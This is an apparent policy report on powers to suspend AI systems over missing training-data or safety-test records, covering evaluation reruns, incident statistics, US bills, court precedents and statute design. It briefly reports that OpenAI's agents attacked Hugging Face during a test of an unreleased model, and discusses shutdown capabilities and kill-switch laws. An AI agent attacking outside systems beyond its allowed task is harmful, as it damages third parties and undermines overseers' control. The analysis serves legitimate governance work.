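When reviewers rerun a test, they should ask each question several times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for one small model, a single answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers on 92.5% of questions. At that rate, a single run of a 300-question test would differ from the majority verdict on about 22 questions. Three answers per question raised the match to 95%.

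Rerunning a flawed test does not correct its errors. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 AI agents on a test that simulates airline customer service, and found that 25 of its 50 tasks had errors, which the scores alone would not have revealed. Some tasks had ambiguous instructions, and in others the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Once they removed the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed five times in a row rose from 21% to 40% on average.

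The logs can also reveal leaks that a search of the training data would miss. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports discovering, only after its evaluations were finished, that the official setup for a related test had given the agent real test examples in its instructions.

To catch such problems, reviewers need the full instructions and settings, every step the agent took, its final answer, and the rules and reasoning used to grade it. A long run can fill millions of words, so reviewers will need language models to read most of the logs and people to check a sample. Those models also make mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the original task.

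The size of the training data doesn't affect rerunning tests, which is a big advantage over the other methods.

### What should end a suspension

Most of the data protection authorities' halts ended after the company changed its notices, opt-outs or handling of data, and none required retraining. Suspensions prompted by doubts about provenance or safety tests should have different conditions for ending.

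If the documents still exist, the regulator can lift the suspension once the company has rebuilt its records. Reviewers could use the test above, which allows no more than four missing records in a random sample of 1,000 and requires paperwork for every large batch. This is the cheapest condition, but it suits only data that the company had a right to use.

If the company cannot show such a right, it can remove the disputed data and retrain. The new version needs its own tests, because removing data can make a model worse. If the broker's profiles included most of the applicants over fifty, a tool trained without them might treat older people less fairly. Some developers may offer "unlearning" instead, which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of certain data. A regulator would struggle to check that this had worked, because the methods Zarzecki and Hayes tried often fail to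 identify what was in a model's training data.

When safety tests are missing or doubtful, an outsider can run or repeat them, as the drug regulators require. The European Commission (2025) expects outside evaluators of AI models to use inconsistent methods at first. The regulator, the developer and the evaluator should therefore agree on the model version, the number of runs and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise they may argue about the method instead of whether the model is safe.

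The regulator can also limit a system to the uses the evidence supports. The traffic system could return to the central districts where it has good data and stay off elsewhere. This works when the provider can enforce the limit, but less well when users can ignore it.

A time limit ends a suspension on a set date even if nobody has learned anything new. This protects a company from a slow regulator but does not reduce any danger the system poses. It suits systems whose failures are minor and easy to reverse. For a system that could kill people, the regulator should have to decide again on that date, and the suspension should not end automatically.

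### When nobody can recover the provenance

The hiring company should drop the 300,000 profiles and retrain. For the developer of a frontier model, retraining may be too expensive.

For models released in the EU before 2 August 2025, the Commission does not require retraining or unlearning when information about the training data is no longer available, as long as the developer discloses and justifies the gap. If this rule were permanent, it would reward companies for losing their records.

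For newer models, the regulator should deal with safety and the right to use the data separately, because new tests can settle only the safety question. The regulator could let the model stay on sale if the developer discloses the gap, blocks answers that reproduce long passages or personal details, and leaves the data out of its next model. People who find their data in the dataset should be able to have it removed.

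If the developer no longer has the dataset either, nobody can search it for a particular person, and tests of the model cannot show for certain whether that person's data was in it. The regulator could then set a date for withdrawing the model. Developers usually replace their leading models within a year or two, so a date in that range would cost them much less than an immediate halt.

None of this should apply where there is evidence that the data itself is seriously harmful. *AIBoMGen* cites a Stanford University investigation that found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public image dataset. If a developer cannot show that it removed such material before training an image generator, the regulator should halt the system until the developer has retrained it on clean data, whatever the cost.

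## What would a new power need, and what limits would it face?

A new power to suspend AI systems pending a data review would need a trigger that covers missing records, a time limit, a release condition and a quick appeal. The emergency powers now before Congress would not be enough, because they cover only the largest AI developers and require danger or actual harm, so missing records alone would not trigger them. Courts would probably let a regulator act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards, but would reject a blanket halt that the regulator could not explain. The power would do little about models whose weights are already public, and it would need more skilled reviewers than regulators are likely to have.

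### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study is the main evidence that regulators lack the authority to stop harmful AI. It uses the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 of the 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the rest for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything), and what could have stopped it. Perez decided the cases they coded differently and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

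In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew the system themselves in 76 of the other 241, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32. Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of use within days after one hit a small child, but the incident is counted as having no stop.

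In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, the missing piece was usually legal authority (506 cases) and sometimes technology (126), but the split varies greatly with the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

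The hiring tool belongs with the economic and societal harms, where the missing element was almost always legal. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists documented its racial bias and defendants challenged it, but no one had the job of suspending it. For a robot or an AI agent, a new legal power would achieve much less unless someone also built a way to stop the machine.

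The coding has several weaknesses. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. There is no agreement figure for the split between law and technology, and that split also depends on the rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. If all 236 informational cases in the legal column were really technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 43%. That assumption is extreme, because many informational harms are not deepfakes, but it shows how much the rule could matter.

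The study supports giving someone the authority to stop harmful systems, but it does not show that missing records should trigger a stop. The database mostly contains harms that happened and someone reported, and the coders' questions did not cover the state of the developer's records. The 340 unused stops also suggest that a regulator may have a power and never use it.

### The bills in Congress

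Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut these systems down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

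Under Lieu and Moran's bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But that attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that an order could also stop deployment. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material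 risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A foreseeable risk that exists today is present, so the test may require less urgency than the word "imminent" suggests.

That definition gives Commerce some room to act on missing test records. Suppose a developer had lost the test results showing that its model could not help anyone make a chemical weapon. Commerce could argue that the risk was foreseeable and that no remaining record ruled it out. The developer would answer that losing the results does not make a risk material, and would probably win unless Commerce had other evidence.

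Trahan outlined a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they do this:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations.
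- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on these organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even within the company. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the power is aimed at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process, but their announcement does not explain how a company would appeal or get its model back.

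Another bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closer to a data review. Introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) information about a model's training and safety tests before releasing it (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. The NSA would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so gaps in the training records would matter only if they bore on those dangers.

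None of these bills is law, and any that this Congress does not pass before January will lapse. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities should help the stronger bills, but neither reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

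### Other proposals

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have largely let developers of very expensive models decide when to shut them down. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under their control, state in advance when they would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. They would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, though the attorney general would have had to go to court to enforce this. After the veto, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

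Perez's own scheme would cover other companies as well as the developer. An AI agent may use one company's model, run on another's servers and act through a third's tools, so stopping any one of them may not stop the agent. Perez would require each company to keep the ability to stop its part, and the companies to agree on a joint plan before deployment. To avert serious and imminent harm, the supervising agency could order cloud providers, model-hosting services and similar companies to interrupt a specific activity.

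Perez also wants organisations that use high-risk systems to see the provider's testing procedures. If these organisations brought credible evidence of a problem, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. An employer that noticed the hiring tool shortlisting 50% of men and 38% of women could then seek an evaluation as well as stop using the tool.

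In *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), the engineer Daniel Saparning proposes a scheme in which every system needs a certificate for a particular use in a particular country. Before assessing a system, the authority checks that all the required records exist, such as logs and a history of the data. If any are missing, it refuses the certificate or passes the case to a human reviewer. A system must also reach the required score on each of five measures, one of which covers its records, so good behaviour cannot make up for gaps in its records. Under this scheme, the hiring company could not sell its tool until it had dropped the broker's 300,000 profiles or traced them. But the scheme would mean licensing each use of AI in advance, a much bigger step than creating a power to suspend.

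| Proposal | What triggers a halt | Who decides | Could missing records be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Not alone, but they could support a finding of risk |
| MONITOR Act | No approval for release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, if approval requires records |
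| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptable result before release | Commerce Secretary | Not in an emergency; before release, it depends on the standards |
| American AI Security Act | Failure to follow the NSA's recommendations | NSA, under rules from Commerce | Only if they bear on cyber or weapons risks |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conditions the developer wrote in advance | The developer | Only if the developer's conditions covered them |
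| Perez | Serious and imminent harm | Agency supervising the system | No |
| Saparning | Missing evidence, a low score or a later incident | Certifying authority | Yes |

The hiring company is outside all five federal bills because it builds on another company's model and its sales are small. Federal law could have reduced what the regulator knows. Trahan's office said the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act's list of what developers must document does not mention where training data came from. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that give more protection.

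No bill gives a regulator a specific power to stop safety tests because the records are poor. The FRONTIER Act's power over development could probably cover a laboratory test that was itself catastrophically dangerous. The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. An order that stopped only deployment would therefore let outside evaluators keep working, and they could find the evidence needed to lift the order.

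### What courts would require

Hornbeck v. Salazar (2010) shows how a broad suspension can fail. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, halted drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that served the drilling industry sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the moratorium. The judge found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained why an accident on one rig made all the others dangerous, or why it had chosen 500 feet. The department's report had also implied that outside experts supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the safety recommendations.

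In July the department issued a new suspension based on the rigs' equipment instead of the water depth, and gave fuller reasons for it. It lifted the suspension in October.

An order suspending every hiring tool because one vendor had lost its records would have the same weakness as the first moratorium. It would be much easier to defend suspending all the tools trained on the same broker's profiles, because the shared source is a reason to doubt each of them.

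US law does not always require a hearing before a suspension. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in a horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but held that the law violated his rights because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. A trainer could therefore serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified.

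Article 18 of the EU's Regulation 2019/1020 sets similar limits. An authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and tell the company how to challenge it. As with the Commission's measures against models, the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, or a hearing soon afterwards if the case is urgent.

EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so an authority that could protect applicants by sending employers back to an earlier version of the hiring tool should not recall the tool. US courts do not apply a general proportionality test to agency orders, but as Hornbeck shows, they may ask why the agency chose such a broad measure, which often leads to the same result.

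Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The company would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Asking for reconsideration would not pause the order, and the bill sets no end date for it and no conditions for resuming. Anthropic's Fable 5 model was offline for almost three weeks from 12 June 2026, and access returned before any judge could rule, so deadlines for reviewers matter as much as deadlines for the company.

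Trade secrets limit what a regulator can publish more than what it can demand. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that required it to submit safety data. The Supreme Court held that the government could require the data as a condition of sale. But it also held that trade secrets in the data were property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed them after promising confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act would have officials write rules on protecting trade secrets and on how developers justify redactions. Perez says a provider should not be able to avoid scrutiny just by labelling material as sensitive.

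### Objections to the power

The power could punish vendors that keep honest records. Suppose one in five of these vendors has records that reveal a fault, and each fault leads to a 60-day halt. Vendors with honest records would then lose 12 days on average. If a vendor without records gets only a warning and can satisfy the regulator with a few days of new tests, vendors would lose less time by keeping no records.

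Longer halts for missing records would correct this, but they would also hurt innocent employers. A fine for failing to keep records is better because only the vendor pays it. The regulator can also give a vendor that reports its own fault time to correct it before any halt, much as California does with driverless-car companies that admit a gap. Connecticut has gone further with a pilot that runs from 2027 to 2030. Private organisations will check AI models, and the state cannot use their findings in its enforcement. This makes it safe for companies to be candid, but a regulator that copied it could not use some of the best evidence to justify a suspension.

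A government could also use the power against companies it dislikes. Almost every developer has gaps in its records, so officials could nearly always find a reason for a suspension. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic makes this worry realistic, and several of the bills would give the new power to the Commerce Department, which issued that directive.

The government stopped Anthropic's models without a statute written for suspending AI models, so refusing to pass one would not protect companies. A law that published the triggers for a halt, required written reasons and provided quick review would give officials less discretion than export-control law does. It would have to bar them from using export controls to get around those limits, or they could keep doing so. Congress could also require a judge's approval for any halt longer than a few days, but judges are not experts in AI and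 may take time to understand the evidence.

A suspension may cut users off from a service they depend on. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or keep water running. None of the US continuity rules or AI laws that Perez examined requires this. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version. These measures work well for a hospital tool that has a predecessor, but less well for a general-purpose model, because thousands of companies may have built products around its latest version without preparing a replacement. The regulator should therefore announce the date of a halt in advance unless the danger is too urgent.

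Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Italy's order against DeepSeek did not stop other companies from running DeepSeek's R1 model, and SB 1047 would have covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. Perez proposes orders to the large platforms and cloud companies that host such models. These orders would make a model harder to use but would not reach copies on private computers. A developer under suspicion could also publish its weights to make a suspension pointless. The law could reduce this problem by requiring a records check before a powerful model's weights become public, but many researchers and small companies rely on open models and would reasonably object to a check that took months.

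Regulators may not have the staff to finish a review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal check on new models would be only as strong as the capacity of the agency that runs it. But it adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

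If five laboratories each released six frontier models a year and a team took 30 days to review each model, three teams could review them all. If each review took 60 days, five teams could. Reviewing 2,000 hiring tools and other high-risk systems for two weeks each would take 77 teams a year. A regulator could therefore review every frontier model, but would have to choose which other systems to review through complaints, tips and random checks.

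Private reviewers could help, although Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The number of private reviewers may grow soon, since the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

The law must also state what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could then release its model, so an agency without enough staff would approve models by default. Under the FDA's rules on clinical holds, the drug trial stays on hold. The FDA's approach makes sense where a failure could kill people. For a hiring tool, the halt should end, because employers and the vendor should not suffer for the regulator's delay.

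### What the statute would have to contain

These are the elements in roughly the order in which a case would reach them. Those marked "disputed" divide the proposals or their critics.

1. **Coverage (disputed).** The federal bills cover only the most advanced models, while the EU's AI Act also covers sensitive uses such as hiring, whatever the developer's size. A law that left out smaller companies would miss the hiring company entirely.
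2. **A duty to keep records (disputed for training data).** The law should list the records and how long companies must keep them. They should include the history of each batch of data and the full transcripts of safety tests.
3. **Access to the records (disputed).** Companies that supply data or models should have to answer the regulator too. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private organisations.
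4. **The ability to stop.** Companies should be able to shut a system down, go back to an earlier version and tell users what to do in the meantime.
5. **A trigger (disputed).** This is the widest disagreement, because most proposals require danger or harm, while a data review needs a power to act on missing evidence. A compromise would allow an immediate halt for refusal of access, signs of falsification or serious danger, and a halt for missing records only after a deadline to replace them.
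6. **A decision-maker (disputed).** The choices include a cabinet secretary, an independent regulator and a judge. The agency could act alone for the first few days and then need a judge's approval.
7. **A narrow order (disputed for laboratory tests).** The order should name the version, use or data that it covers. It should leave safety tests alone unless a test is itself dangerous or unlawful.
8. **Reasons and a hearing.** The company should receive written reasons at once, and a hearing before the halt or within days of it.
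9. **Preservation.** The company should have to keep the model, the logs and the disputed data as they were when the order arrived, in a form that nobody can use for anything else. The AI Kill Switch Act already requires companies to preserve weights and operating data.
10. **A time limit (disputed).** Perez would have every order expire unless the agency justified it again, while the AI Kill Switch Act sets no limit.
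11. **A release condition.** The order should state what the company must show and who will check it. It should allow more than one way back, such as tracing the data or retraining without it.
12. **An appeal (disputed).** The main question is whether an appeal pauses the order. A court could have the power to pause a halt over missing records but not one over a serious and immediate danger.
13. **Money and staff.** The law should fund enough reviewers to meet its own deadlines.
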